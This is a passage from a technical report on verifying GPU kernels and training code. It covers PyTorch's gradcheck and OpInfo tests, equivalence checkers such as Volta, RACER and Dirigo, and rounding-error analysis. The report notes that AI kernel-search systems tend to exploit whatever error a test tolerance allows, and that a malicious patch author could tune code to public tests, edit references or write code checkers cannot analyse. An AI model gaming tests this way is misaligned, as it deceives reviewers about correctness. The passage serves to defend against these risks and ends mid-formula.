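Loose limits may cause more trouble as AI systems write more GPU kernels. Driscoll and colleagues list several projects that use AI this way, including Kevin-32B, a language model trained by reinforcement learning specifically to write kernels. Some companies combine tests with program analysis or review by AI agents, but none of the listed projects formally guarantees that the code is correct.

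An AI system that generates many versions and keeps the fastest one that passes will tend to use whatever error the test allows, even if nobody intends it to. If a benchmark accepts outputs within 1% of the reference, a version that skips a small correction and is 0.9% off will beat an accurate version that takes slightly longer. A fixed tolerance that worked well for human programmers, who mostly try to write the right formula, may be too loose for an automated search. Benchmarks could reduce the problem by also checking for a constant error and using inputs the system has not seen.

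### False alarms and missed faults

Strict tolerances waste time when they reject correct code. In one Red Hat issue report, 43 tests failed because a tolerance of 0.01 was too strict for calculations with 4-bit integers. Another test failed because of a problem in code generation, and somebody had to separate that failure from the 43 false alarms. If this happens often, developers will be tempted to loosen every tolerance that makes tests fail.

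A check on the average signed error could in theory catch small biases while rarely raising false alarms. If errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, a limit of five standard errors would produce a false alarm about once in 1.7 million comparisons. The constant 0.5% error would be more than 40 times that limit. In practice, correct code can have a small bias because its elements share a rounding error. It would be safer to measure the existing version's average error first and ask for an explanation if the new version's is much worse. The check could start as a warning to reviewers, since nobody yet knows how often it would flag legitimate patches.

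Some failures will remain unclear. Another Red Hat report describes a standard PyTorch test in which 9 of 36 elements were outside the limits. The largest difference was about 0.00003, three times the absolute tolerance. The cause could be a bug or just a different order of addition on that machine. If the test can also run in fp64, a difference that shrinks to almost nothing was probably rounding, but if it stays the same size, the formula needs a closer look.

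## PyTorch's gradient and operator tests

A comparison test needs a second version of the computation, and for a derivative, the forward pass can supply one. PyTorch's gradcheck function changes an input slightly, measures how much the output changes, and compares the resulting slope with the gradient from the backward pass. PyTorch's developers run gradcheck automatically on many operators using OpInfo, a database of operators, sample inputs and expected properties.

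### How gradcheck tests a derivative

PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026) gives the formula for the estimate, a central difference:

(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h,

where h is a small step. For f(x) = x³, this works out to 3x² + h². The true derivative at x = 2 is 12, and with the default step of 0.000001 the estimate is too high by only 0.000000000001. Stepping in one direction only, with (f(x + h) − f(x)) / h, would give an error of about 0.000006.

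Gradcheck then applies the usual tolerance rule, with the estimate as the expected value. The current defaults in PyTorch's *torch.autograd.gradcheck.gradcheck* are an rtol of 0.001 and an atol of 0.00001, so the largest accepted difference here is 0.001 × 12 + 0.00001 = 0.01201. A backward pass that is 0.05% too large returns 12.006 and passes, while one that is 0.2% too large returns 12.024 and fails.

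That limit is loose for such a smooth function. In fp64, rounding leaves the estimate accurate to about nine digits, so a tester could tighten both tolerances and catch errors hundreds of times smaller. Functions that curve sharply need looser tolerances. The absolute tolerance also hides errors in very small derivatives. At x = 0.001 the derivative of x³ is 0.000003, so the test would miss a backward pass that returned zero.

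PyTorch designed gradcheck's defaults for fp64 inputs and warns that the check will probably fail in lower precision. In the same example, fp32 numbers near 2 and 8 are too far apart for such a small step, so the estimate comes out at about 11.44 and gradcheck would reject the correct answer of 12. In bf16, both 2.000001 and 1.999999 round to 2, so the estimate is zero. A bigger step reduces the rounding problem but makes the formula itself less accurate. With a step of 0.25, the estimate before any rounding is 12.0625, which is 0.5% too high.

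Gradcheck can also fail where a function has a corner. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a slope of 0 below zero and 1 above it. The central difference at zero is 0.5, while a backward pass may reasonably return 0. Test writers therefore have good reason to avoid such points, but some faults occur only there, so the forward pass needs its own test at exactly those values.

### Full and fast mode

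Most operators have many inputs and outputs. An operator that turns one 5 × 5 matrix into another has 25 inputs, 25 outputs and 625 derivatives, which form a table called the Jacobian. Gradcheck estimates these derivatives by moving each input up and down, which takes 50 forward runs. It also computes them by running the backward pass for each output, then compares the two sets of values. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a more realistic size in a language model, this method would need about 34 million forward runs. Gradient tests therefore use very small inputs.

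Gradcheck's fast mode compares a single number, vᵀJu, instead of the full Jacobian J. This number is a sum of all the derivatives, weighted by the random vectors u and v. Gradcheck estimates it from two forward runs that move every input at once, in proportion to u, and calculates it again from a backward pass weighted by v.

The fast mode applies the 0.1% tolerance to the weighted sum of the derivatives, so it can miss a small error in one of them. PyTorch describes this mode as quicker without any loss of correctness, which seems right for large errors only. Suppose the Jacobian has 100 derivatives, all equal to 1, and the backward pass gets one wrong by 5%. The full comparison rejects it. If the weights are roughly equal, the sum is off by only 0.05%, and the fast mode accepts it. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel.

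The public `gradcheck` function uses the full comparison unless the user asks for the fast one. PyTorch's own tests use an internal wrapper with different defaults, introduced in *Internal gradcheck wrapper in testing._internal that sets certain flags to True*. A reviewer has to look at both the wrapper and the operator's own settings to know how thoroughly a test checked a derivative.

### What gradcheck takes for granted

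Gradcheck tests whether the backward pass matches the forward pass, not whether the forward pass is correct. If an operator that should compute x³ computes 1.01x³, and its backward pass uses the derivative 3.03x², the two agree. Catching the error requires an independent reference for the forward pass.

The check also covers only what the operator returns. The InstanceNorm sign error, for example, affected a running average that the operator updated as a side effect, so the derivatives of its output could be correct while the average was wrong.

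A companion function, gradgradcheck, tests second derivatives by treating the backward pass as a function, F(x, v) = vᵀJ(x), and running gradcheck on it. For x³, F is 3x²v, and its derivatives are 6xv with respect to x and 3x² with respect to v. gradgradcheck doesn't test whether the first derivative is correct. If the backward pass wrongly returned 3.3x²v and PyTorch differentiated that formula correctly, gradgradcheck would pass, although gradcheck would fail. Ordinary training uses only first derivatives, so gradcheck matters more here.

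Gradcheck also includes some smaller tests. One feeds a gradient of zero into the backward pass and checks that the result is zero, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd.gradcheck*. This would expose a backward pass that adds a fixed amount regardless of the gradient it receives.

Gradcheck also runs the backward pass twice on the same inputs and requires the results to differ by no more than `nondet_tol`, which is 0 by default. The developers added this setting because some legitimate GPU code gives slightly different sums each time, and PyTorch's *Allow nondet_tol for nondeterminism in gradcheck and gradgradcheck* acknowledges that the check makes only two attempts. If a missing barrier between GPU threads changed the result in 1% of runs, one check would catch it about 2% of the time. Over 100 independent checks, the chance of catching it at least once rises to about 86%,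 but the developers would see a test that fails only occasionally, much like the unreliable tests they routinely dismiss.

### How an OpInfo entry generates tests

An OpInfo entry describes one operator. It lists the number formats the operator supports on each kind of device and contains a function that produces sample inputs. It can also name a reference implementation in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work.

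Developers write each test once, as a template, and PyTorch combines it with the entries when the test file loads. A template that applies to three device types and four number formats produces 12 tests for a single operator. For example, `test_matmul_cuda_float32` tests matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA GPU in fp32. According to PyTorch, this lets the project check thousands of combinations without a handwritten test for each.

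The generated tests include:

- gradcheck and gradgradcheck, if the operator supports derivatives;
- a comparison with NumPy, if the entry names a reference;
- a comparison between different ways of calling the operator, such as the version that returns a new tensor and the version that overwrites its input;
- a comparison between ordinary inputs and the same numbers in an unusual memory layout;
- checks on the list of supported number formats and on error messages.

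Only a few of these tests would reveal a wrong formula. If every way of calling an operator runs the same faulty code, the results will all be wrong but still agree. In comments in *torch / testing / _internal / opinfo / core.py*, PyTorch's developers warn that writing an entry usually doesn't establish that an operator works, and that its author normally has to add specific tests. Operators that act on each number separately, such as sine or addition, are an exception, because PyTorch compares them with NumPy on a large range of values. Most of these comments date from 2021, so some details may have changed.

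When PyTorch compares an operator with its NumPy reference, it converts bf16 inputs to fp32 because NumPy doesn't support bf16. The expected answer is then more accurate than the answer under test. PyTorch doesn't also compare CPU and GPU results for operators that have a NumPy reference, according to a comment in its operator tests. This saves time, but the CPU and GPU results could differ by up to twice the tolerance.

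Sample inputs are small because many tests use them. The standard lengths for a tensor's dimensions are 20, 10, 5 and 3. Some tests use only the first sample. Developers can supply a larger set, called reference inputs, but only a few tests use it.

A separate file, *test_torchinductor_opinfo.py*, applies the same entries to compiled code. In PyTorch 2.6, its settings included fp16, fp32 and fp64, but a comment marked bf16 as not tested. Other compiler tests do use bf16, including the whole-model benchmarks whose tolerances developers have loosened, but errors in those benchmarks are harder to trace to their source.

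### Skips, expected failures and other exceptions

Not every generated test suits every operator, so OpInfo entries also record exceptions:

| Exception | What happens | Does anyone learn when the problem goes away? |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | The test does not run | No |
| Expected failure | The test runs and has to fail | Yes, because an unexpected pass counts as an error |
| Tolerance override | The test accepts a larger difference | No |
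| Nondeterminism tolerance | Gradcheck accepts a difference between two backward runs | No |

Expected failures are better than skips because they don't go out of date unnoticed. In PyTorch's *Various OpInfo architecture improvements*, a developer changed a list of skips to expected failures and found that some of the operators no longer failed, so PyTorch had been skipping tests it could have used. However, a test that already fails can't reveal a second fault.

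An exception can specify a test, a device and a set of number formats, and any field left blank matches everything. If an entry turns a test off only for bf16, removing bf16 from the entry turns the test off for every format, including the fp64 version that gradcheck needs. A reviewer therefore needs to check which fields are blank, even in a one-line change.

Contributors make such edits for ordinary reasons. When two backward runs differ, gradcheck prints instructions for anyone adding an operator to file an issue and then set a tolerance in the OpInfo entry. When a test of batched gradients fails, the error message includes instructions for turning that test off. But when the fast mode fails and the full comparison passes, the suggested workaround is to use the full comparison, which makes testing stricter.

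Two other parts of an entry deserve the same attention as skips. The sample-input function determines which values the tests try. Another function selects the part of the output that gradcheck examines. For example, when an operator returns the sign and the logarithm of a matrix's determinant, PyTorch uses this function to select the logarithm, because only the logarithm has a useful derivative. The choice might be harder to justify in other entries.

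A project could make these edits easier to review by comparing the generated tests before and after a patch. A bot could list every test that disappeared, became an expected failure or got a looser limit, and flag any patch that also changed the tested operator's arithmetic.

### Coverage of the four kinds of change

PyTorch's gradient and operator tests protect some parts of training much better than others:

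| Kind of change | Well covered | Partly covered | Mostly outside these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Derivative formulas that run in fp64 | Compiled versions | How training code weights and combines gradients |
| Randomness | | Derivatives of random operators with a fixed seed | Distributions, independence and shared seeds |
| Precision | Large errors on small inputs | Low-precision code with a NumPy reference | Long sums and GPU kernels without an fp64 version |
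| Communication | | Arithmetic on a single device | Collectives and the splitting of a model across GPUs |

Zhang and colleagues divide silent bugs into nine types and list a fully general test for only one, wrong gradients. They argue that to test for wrong outputs, a tester has to know what each function should return. Derivative formulas are therefore unusually easy to check.

But correct formulas don't guarantee a correct training gradient. In the loss-averaging error, every operator had the right derivative, but the training code gave tokens the wrong weights. In the DeepSpeed bug, the GPU calculated the gradients properly, but most of them never reached the optimiser. One test could have exposed both errors by comparing the gradients the optimiser receives from a single batch with those it receives from the same examples split into micro-batches of unequal length. To catch the DeepSpeed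 bug, the test would have to use DeepSpeed's memory-saving option.

Fast attention code often runs only in fp16 or bf16, where gradcheck's default settings don't work. Testing a plain fp64 version of attention exercises different code, so gradcheck could miss the rounding fault in FlashAttention-3. To find such faults, a tester can save bf16 inputs from late in a training run and compare the fast GPU kernel's gradients on them with those of a plain fp64 program.

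**Large tensors.** A sum over 20 numbers fits into one block of GPU threads, so it may never run the code that combines results from several blocks. It is also too short for a low-precision running total to grow so large that further additions are rounded away. Some faults appear only with far larger inputs. For example, *ATTUNE* lists a normalisation operator that overflows above about 2.1 billion elements.

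Calculating a full Jacobian at that size is infeasible, but a tester can often split the tensor into smaller pieces and compare results. If an operator normalises each row separately, processing the whole tensor should give the same output, up to rounding, as processing it a few rows at a time. For long sums, the tester can use numbers whose exact total is known. A bf16 tensor with 2.1 billion elements takes about 4 gigabytes, so a project could run these tests each night instead of on every patch.

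**Random operators.** Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen numbers to zero and scales up the rest. This randomness needs separate tests because it can make gradcheck compute the wrong slope. Suppose dropout removes half its inputs and doubles the others. If gradcheck moves an input of 1 up slightly and dropout keeps it, the output is about 2. If gradcheck then moves the input down and dropout removes it, the output is 0. Dividing the difference by 0.000002, the gap between the two inputs, gives a slope of about a million. The correct slope is 2 if the input is kept and 0 if it is removed. The test has to fix the random seed so that both runs drop the same numbers.

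With a fixed seed, gradcheck can confirm the derivative for one set of random choices, but it doesn't test whether those choices have the right probabilities. Comparing devices is also difficult because, as Zhang and colleagues note, random functions can produce different outputs in correct code and cause false alarms. A statistical test works better. If dropout should remove each of a million numbers independently with 10% probability, the standard error of the observed share is 0.03 percentage points, so a true rate of 10.2% would be more than six standard errors too high.

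Even that would miss faults in how parts of a program share random numbers. The separate windows in verl-omni could each have been random. A test needs to check that processors share a random choice when they should and choose independently otherwise. It should also run compiled code twice with the same seed and confirm the numbers repeat, which would expose bugs like the one where torch.compile removed the instruction that set the seed.

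**Optimisers and collectives.** PyTorch instructs contributors to add OpInfo entries for new operators in five parts of the library, but not in the parts that contain optimisers or collectives (operations that communicate between processors). This is understandable, because training doesn't differentiate an optimiser's update, and a collective needs several processes to run.

A tester can check an optimiser by giving it a fixed series of gradients and comparing 100 updates with those from a simple fp64 program written from the published formula. The test should include parameter groups with different learning rates and weight decay. To check a collective operation, the tester can choose inputs that show which contribution was handled wrongly. If four GPUs contribute 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, their sum should be 1,111 on every GPU. A result of 1,101 means the second contribution is missing, and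 1,211 means the third was counted twice.

An operator test usually makes one call with new inputs, so it can miss bugs that appear only after several calls. The torch.compile bug that returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 gave the right answer on the first four calls. A test that made repeated calls, each changing the program's internal state, would have found it in seconds. Detecting slower effects, such as the rounding errors that destabilised training after thousands of steps, requires running the new code and a more precise version for longer from the same saved model and comparing the results.

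### The value of catching gross errors

Despite these gaps, gradcheck will usually catch a reversed sign, a missing factor of two or a derivative formula with two arguments swapped within seconds, even if nobody suspects the patch. Human reviewers in the experiments with planted faults often missed much simpler mistakes. To pass gradcheck, an altered derivative in ordinary fp64 code has to stay within roughly 0.1% of the correct value, except where derivatives are tiny. An error that small across the whole gradient does no more harm than a slightly wrong learning rate, so an attacker would gain little from it.

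PyTorch also has separate tests for optimisers, probability distributions, attention and distributed training, so code that OpInfo doesn't cover may still be tested elsewhere. Some of these tests cover deliberate gaps. For example, PyTorch keeps the operations that update many tensors together, which optimisers use for speed, out of the main OpInfo list because they need specialised tests, and gives them their own OpInfo class. Other libraries can also use gradcheck, which is a public function, but they don't have to.

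Passing the tests is weaker evidence that a patch is correct when its author is malicious, because PyTorch's tests are public and an attacker can revise the patch until it passes before submitting it. Fresh inputs would make this less reliable. For every numerical patch, a project could modify its existing tests, much as AlignGuard did for the compiler, to use shapes, values and seeds that the patch's author hasn't seen. Saving those inputs would let developers reproduce any failure.

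## Proving that two kernels or tensor programs compute the same function

Equivalence checking means proving that two programs give the same output for every permitted input, including untested ones. Recent tools can do this for many GPU kernels in seconds or minutes. Most work with exact numbers instead of rounded ones, so they are good at catching wrong formulas but can't detect a loss of precision.

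### Turning a program into algebra

The usual method is symbolic execution. The checker runs a program on variables instead of numbers, and each instruction adds to a formula. In an example from Vu and Tan, one program adds x and y and squares the result, which gives (x + y)². Another computes x² + 2xy + y². The checker subtracts one formula from the other and simplifies the result to zero, so the programs agree for every x and y.

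Driscoll and colleagues built a checker called Volta, which can prove that the plain and FlashAttention versions of softmax are equivalent. Their example has four scores, but two scores, a and b, are enough to show the method. For the second output, the plain version gives

e^b / (e^a + e^b).

The FlashAttention version starts with a as its largest score and 1 as its running sum. When it reaches b, the largest score becomes M, the larger of a and b. The program multiplies the old sum by e^(a − M) and adds e^(b − M), so the second output is

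e^(b − M) / (e^(a − M) + e^(b − M)).

To compare the two fractions, the checker can multiply each numerator by the other denominator and subtract:

e^b × (e^(a − M) + e^(b − M)) − e^(b − M) × (e^a + e^b).

Multiplying out gives e^(a + b − M) + e^(2b − M) − e^(a + b − M) − e^(2b − M), which is zero, so the two versions compute the same function.

Driscoll and colleagues proved that this approach always gives an answer for a large class of formulas. A sum of exponentials with different exponents, each multiplied by a polynomial, is zero everywhere only if every polynomial is zero. The checker therefore groups terms with the same exponent and tests whether each group's polynomial is zero. Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, could not solve the harder attention examples.

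GPU code is also harder to check because its thousands of threads can run in many different orders. Volta runs them in one fixed order and records which thread reads or writes each memory location. If one thread reads a number that another thread writes, with no barrier between the read and the write, Volta reports a data race, which means the result could depend on timing. If there is no race, every possible order gives the same formula. Driscoll and colleagues confirmed the central step of that argument with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

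### Rewrites made by a compiler

Compilers speed up models by replacing some operations with faster equivalents. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) checked these replacement rules in XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs. XLA's developers expect most of its rules to hold for tensors of any size and any rank (number of dimensions), but had previously relied on unit tests.

A rule can be right for tensors of one rank and wrong for those of another. In one of the paper's examples, the first program keeps the first half of a list, the second keeps every other number, and both then replace everything after the first number with zero. From the list 5, 6, 7, 8, both produce 5, 0. With a square table, the last step clears only the positions outside the first row and first column. The two programs take the remaining numbers from different places in the original table, so their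 results disagree.

It is impossible to check every rank separately. Arora and colleagues showed that each rule needs checking only up to a certain rank, because a rule that holds up to that rank holds for all higher ones. TensorRight calculates this rank and passes the cases up to it to Z3. Of 175 rules in XLA, they could express 121 in TensorRight's language and prove 115, almost all within a second. Earlier automatic tools could express at most 18 and couldn't prove them for every rank.

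TensorRight's main gap is operations such as reshape, which rearrange a tensor's dimensions. Its proofs also apply only to rules as written in TensorRight's language, not to the C++ code that XLA runs. If a patch changed the C++ code and nobody updated the TensorRight version, the old proof would still succeed.

Proofs can also make legitimate optimisations easier to accept. XLA's developers had limited one rule to simple cases, with a comment saying that they refused to think about the rest. TensorRight proved a more general version of the rule correct.

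### Plans for splitting a model across processors

When a framework divides a model among GPUs, it has to combine their results correctly. Suppose a layer computes x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, and each of two GPUs computes one product. An all-reduce then adds the products and gives both GPUs the total. Without the all-reduce, the first GPU would have only x₁w₁, and comparing that with the original formula would show a difference of x₂w₂.

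In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) prove that a plan for dividing a model's training is mathematically equivalent to the undivided model. They report doing this for training plans for Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). To make the problem manageable, the tool checks the plan in stages and replaces the tensors with smaller ones in a way meant to preserve the answer. It takes the description of the undivided model as correct, so it would not detect an error in it.

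*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) reports that TrainVerify takes days to check Llama-3.1-405B, and presents a faster tool, Scalify, which finished each of its checks within minutes on an ordinary six-core computer. Scalify is faster because it treats a divided tensor as one object instead of following every element. However, its evaluation covered only programs that run a trained model, so it did not test the backward pass or gradient exchange.

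*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) groups Scalify with tools that try to turn one program into the other by applying known rewrite rules. A reviewer then also has to trust the rules, and a missing rule could prevent a proof even when the programs are equivalent. The paper also describes a way to discover new rules during the check, for comparing versions of a model written in different frameworks.

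### Volta and ProofWright

A proof about a plan doesn't cover the GPU kernels that carry out each step. Volta checks these kernels by reading their PTX, the lowest-level instruction language that NVIDIA documents publicly. Several GPU programming languages compile to PTX, so the check doesn't depend on which one was used or on whether a person, a compiler or an AI model wrote the kernel.

Driscoll and colleagues used Volta to prove 26 GPU kernels equivalent to their references, including a few sanity checks that compared a reference with itself. The kernels covered sums, matrix multiplication, convolution and attention. One was a convolution that an AI model had optimised over 13 rounds until it ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version. The longest check took less than three minutes. Volta also rejected three of the seven GPU kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because of data races.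 It detected five races that developers had already found in public projects, two of them in the training framework Megatron-LM, and accepted the corrected versions.

These were selected examples, so the 26 successes can't be used to estimate a success rate. Volta needs to know all tensor sizes in advance, and a program's branches and memory addresses can't depend on the data. That rules out sorting, which some large models use to decide which part of the network should handle each token. Volta also doesn't support square roots, which many normalisation layers need. It compares only the first block of threads in each program and assumes that the other blocks behave the same way.

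According to Vu and Tan, ProofWright has an AI model annotate a GPU kernel with statements that should be true at various points in the code, and a separate program then verifies them. This establishes that the code uses memory and threads safely. ProofWright can also connect a kernel to a PyTorch specification, but in its evaluation it did so only for some kernels that process each element separately. People also had to confirm by hand that the annotations matched the specification, because a wrong annotation could lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

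### RACER's results on 2,408 GPU kernels

Vu and Tan's RACER also reads PTX, but it runs every thread block and can follow a computation through several GPU kernels. One bug it analysed was in the language-model library vLLM, in the step that encodes word positions by combining pairs of numbers. With four numbers, x₀ to x₃, the correct first output is c·x₀ − s·x₁, where c and s come from a table. The faulty GPU kernel paired x₀ with x₂ and computed c·x₀ − s·x₂. The two outputs differ by s·(x₁ − x₂), which is 1 when s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. RACER reports such an input, so a reviewer can run both programs and see the disagreement.

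RACER first tries to simplify the difference between the two programs' outputs to zero. If that fails, it tests particular numbers, using exact fractions or guaranteed bounds instead of ordinary floating-point arithmetic. It then uses Z3 to search for an input that makes the programs' outputs differ. If none of these methods is conclusive, RACER returns "unknown".

RACER reuses a proof when another output has the same formula with different input names. For one GPU kernel from a backward pass, 16 proofs covered 8,192 outputs.

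Vu and Tan tried each of the 2,408 GPU kernels in one or more configurations, with fixed tensor sizes and numbers of threads:

| Result | GPU kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one proof and no recorded warning | 1,698 | 70.5% |
| Possible bug | 197 | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 14 | 0.6% |
| RACER could not run the code | 499 | 20.7% |

The 197 possible bugs include 77 GPU kernels with a proven difference from the reference, 23 with an "unknown" answer, and 110 with a warning about memory or a data race. Some kernels belong to more than one group. Dividing the study's 82 confirmed or reported bugs by 197 would not give RACER's accuracy, because the 82 are distinct faults and one fault can affect several GPU kernels.

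Each proof behind the 70.5% figure covers every permitted input value, but only in the configuration that RACER checked, so it does not show that the GPU kernel is correct in general. For example, the kernel that wrote 4,096 values into space for 64 works correctly when the output has 4,096 values, so a check at that size alone would have missed the bug.

A check for the loss-averaging error could fail in the same way. If the configuration gave every micro-batch the same number of tokens, a checker would correctly prove that the right and wrong formulas are equal. If the token counts differed, it would find a difference. So even when testers no longer have to choose values, they still have to choose sizes carefully.

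Vu and Tan also ran Volta on the 82 bugs, and it detected nine. In 41 cases it stopped at an instruction it didn't support. In three others, the two programs divided the output among thread blocks differently, so comparing the first block of each did not compare the same part of the output. Four more required it to analyze several GPU kernels in sequence.

This comparison favours RACER because the bugs were found using RACER. It exposed 76 of the 82 automatically, and the researchers found the other six by reading code for which it returned "unknown". The set contains no bugs that RACER overlooked, so the result doesn't measure what share of all bugs RACER would find. It does suggest that RACER can handle much more of the code in real libraries than Volta can.

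### Checking one output position at a time

In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) propose checking only a few output positions, but for all possible inputs. They reason that a bug may appear only on unusual inputs, but when it does, it will usually affect many positions. Their tool, Dirigo, traces one position back to the inputs that can influence it, then uses Z3 to check whether the two programs can ever differ there.

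One of their bugs shows how random inputs can miss an error. A program adds a column of numbers and passes the total through GELU, a function that returns almost zero for strongly negative inputs. The optimised GPU kernel added only half of the column. With the test's random inputs, the full and half totals were usually both so negative that GELU returned almost zero. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the largest difference was 0.0005, far below the tolerance of 0.01. Dirigo detected the missing half of the sum at the first position.

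The researchers ran Dirigo on 6,988 AI-written programs that had passed the tests in KernelBench, a benchmark for fast GPU code. It found 600 (8.6%) faulty. Another 3,341 were correct at every position checked, with at least five checked in each, including 1,646 for which Dirigo checked every position. It ran out of time on 1,175 and could not handle 1,872. Many of the programs were near copies of one another, so the 600 faulty programs represent far fewer independent mistakes.

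Dirigo found 374 of the 600 while running the code symbolically, mostly because of data races or invalid memory use. The other 226 computed something different from the reference, and 218 of these differed at the first position checked. Two differed at far fewer positions, one of them at only about 0.1%. A search that favoured boundaries and special cases found that difference after 1,289 positions, while checking positions in order had not found it after 9,083.

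Checking a few positions therefore works well against common mistakes but protects much less against a deliberate fault. If a fault affects 0.1% of positions, five random checks have about a 0.5% chance of finding it, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 checks. Checking every position avoids this problem but can be slow. The researchers estimate that, with 40 processor threads, it would take less than an hour for 58% of the programs in which they found no bug, but up to seven years for some others.

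### Gradients, precision, randomness and communication

Symbolic checking works well for catching wrong derivative formulas. If a GPU kernel multiplies every gradient g by 1.005, an error that a bf16 test can accept, the checker finds a nonzero difference of 0.005g. The checker doesn't round, so the code's author can't dismiss the difference as rounding error. It would expose the InstanceNorm sign error in the same way, however small the constant.

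The reference still needs the right derivative. A project could get it by automatically differentiating a simple forward formula rather than writing the backward reference by hand. A reviewer would then have one short formula to check instead of two.

Checks that use exact arithmetic can also reject legitimate approximations. For example, many programs use a faster version of GELU that closely approximates the original. Dirigo therefore has an optional rule that treats the two versions as equal, and another that accepts the GPU's fast approximations of functions such as the exponential. These rules are useful, but each works like a tolerance that applies everywhere, so a patch that adds one deserves as much scrutiny as a patch that loosens a test.

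**Precision.** A checker that uses exact arithmetic will miss a harmful change of number format. Volta ignores conversions between floating-point formats, and Biberstein and colleagues state that Dirigo cannot find bugs caused by insufficient precision. When a kernel adds up a long list of ones in bf16, the running total gets stuck at 256. The accurate fp32 sum has the same formula, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, so the checker proves the two equivalent.

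The rounding faults in FlashAttention would also pass an equivalence check, because their formulas were correct. Replacing FlashAttention's softmax with the plain version, which overflows on large scores, would pass too. An equivalence proof cannot show that an optimisation is numerically safe, although separate methods can prove limits on rounding error.

A simple addition would be a tool that lists every number format a patch changes, since PTX instructions specify the formats they use. A reviewer would then see if a running total had moved from fp32 to bf16, even if the change came from a setting or an automatic conversion. The list wouldn't show whether the change was harmful.

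Random operators are harder to fit into this approach. Driscoll and colleagues' examples do not use random numbers, but a checker could treat each random number r as another input. Dropout with a 10% removal rate would then return 0 if r is below 0.1 and x/0.9 otherwise. Comparing this formula with the reference would expose a wrong scale or threshold, but it would not show that r is spread evenly between 0 and 1 or that draws are independent.

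A computer's random number generator is a fixed calculation that turns a seed into a sequence of numbers, so a checker could in principle compare two generators exactly. The checker would need to support their integer operations, some of which RACER lacks. It would also reject a legitimate new generator that produced different but equally good random numbers. Neither approach would reveal that two processors use the same seed when they should use different ones, unless the check covered the code that sets the seeds.

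Volta and RACER examine GPU kernels on a single device, while TrainVerify and Scalify examine how a model is divided among processors. TrainVerify and Scalify presumably treat an all-reduce as one operation with a defined result. If so, their proofs would not cover a fault inside the communication library, and a project would still have to test the library separately.

The DeepSpeed bug shows how a fault can fall between these levels. The mistake was in ordinary program code that copied gradients to the CPU, so proofs of the individual GPU kernels would all have succeeded. Dirigo comes closer to covering such code because it records the PyTorch operations and GPU kernels that a whole program runs. But the reference programs in its evaluation had only three to six operators, far fewer than a training framework uses.

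### Code and references outside the proof

Even a proof about PTX doesn't cover the instructions that the GPU runs. NVIDIA's tools translate PTX into machine code for each type of chip, and the checkers assume the translation is correct. Somebody submitting a patch to PyTorch can't alter those tools, but they may be able to alter the options a project passes to a compiler. An option that torch.compile passed to GCC caused some of the accidental bugs described earlier.

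Vu and Tan compiled source code with particular versions of two compilers, and a different version or option could produce different code. RACER can also read PTX directly, so projects can reduce this risk by using it to check the PTX from the actual release.

A more immediate risk is that the author of a patch can also edit the reference. If a patch makes the same wrong change to a GPU kernel and its reference, the checker will prove that they agree. The proof also depends on the file that describes the comparison, which in RACER sets the tensor sizes, the permitted inputs and the outputs to compare. If that file leaves out an output, the proof doesn't cover it. For example, a check of only the main result could miss a faulty running average.

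References and comparison files should have a different owner from the optimised code, and a patch that changes both should need separate approval. The checker could also compare each new GPU kernel with the previous version of the reference. When a legitimate patch changes what an operator is supposed to compute, this comparison will fail, and the author will have to explain the change.

### Using a checker in code review

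Many PyTorch operators already have a plain version that can serve as a reference, but for others somebody has to write one. Vu and Tan used independent implementations where they could, and had an AI model draft simple references for some of the rest. In other cases, they compared a GPU kernel with itself under a different configuration that should not affect the result. This needs no reference, but it misses any error that both configurations share.

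References written by AI could save a lot of work, but a model may make the same mistake about an operator in both the reference and the optimised code. A person who knows the mathematics should read the reference. This should be much easier than reading the optimised code, because a reference can be slow and simple. One attention kernel that Volta checked has about 2,000 lines of PTX, whereas the formula for attention fits on one line.

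RACER would be fast enough for many patches. In a sample of 38 GPU kernels that it proved equivalent to their references, a check took 5.5 seconds on average. When Vu and Tan made one dimension of the tensors four times as long, the average rose to 30.3 seconds. At that speed, checking ten configurations would take about five minutes, compared with the six to eight hours of tests that PyTorch runs before merging a patch. Checking a full training plan may take days, so it would be more suitable before a major release or an expensive training run than for every patch.

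Investigating a warning can take longer than running the check. Dirigo reported 226 confirmed differences and another 221 for which it could not find an input that made the real programs produce different outputs. Some of the unconfirmed differences may be bugs, and others may come from how Dirigo models the code. A project could automatically block a patch when the checker supplies an input that reproduces the difference, and ask a specialist to review the remaining warnings.

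The project also needs a rule for code that the checker can't handle. Treating "unknown" as a pass would give an attacker a reason to write code that the checker can't analyse. Treating it as a failure would block a lot of honest work, since RACER could not run about a fifth of the GPU kernels in Vu and Tan's study. A reasonable compromise is to require stronger tests and a second reviewer for such code. The project could also keep a record of which GPU kernels it has proved. If a patch makes one of them impossible to check, its author should explain why the new version needs the unsupported feature and show that the speed-up justifies losing the proof.

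## Rounding-error bounds and bit-for-bit comparison

An equivalence proof covers exact arithmetic, so it can't detect a loss of precision. Two other kinds of evidence account for rounding. A rounding-error bound is a proved limit on how far a program's output can be from the exact answer. A bit-for-bit comparison checks that the old and new versions of the code give the same output, down to the last bit.

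A patch can pass one of these checks and fail the others. For example, the bf16 total that stops at 256 has the same formula as an accurate fp32 sum. Two fp32 programs that add the same numbers in a different order can both have small proven error bounds and still differ in the last digits. Two copies of a program with a wrong derivative match bit for bit.

### The worst case for a sum

The standard model of rounding treats each operation as exact apart from a small relative error. When a computer adds a and b, it returns (a + b)(1 + δ), where δ lies between −u and u. The limit u, called the unit roundoff, is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) in fp32 and 2⁻⁸ (about 0.0039) in bf16. The model assumes that no number is too large or too small for the format.

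Adding three numbers from left to right gives

((x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁) + x₃)(1 + δ₂).

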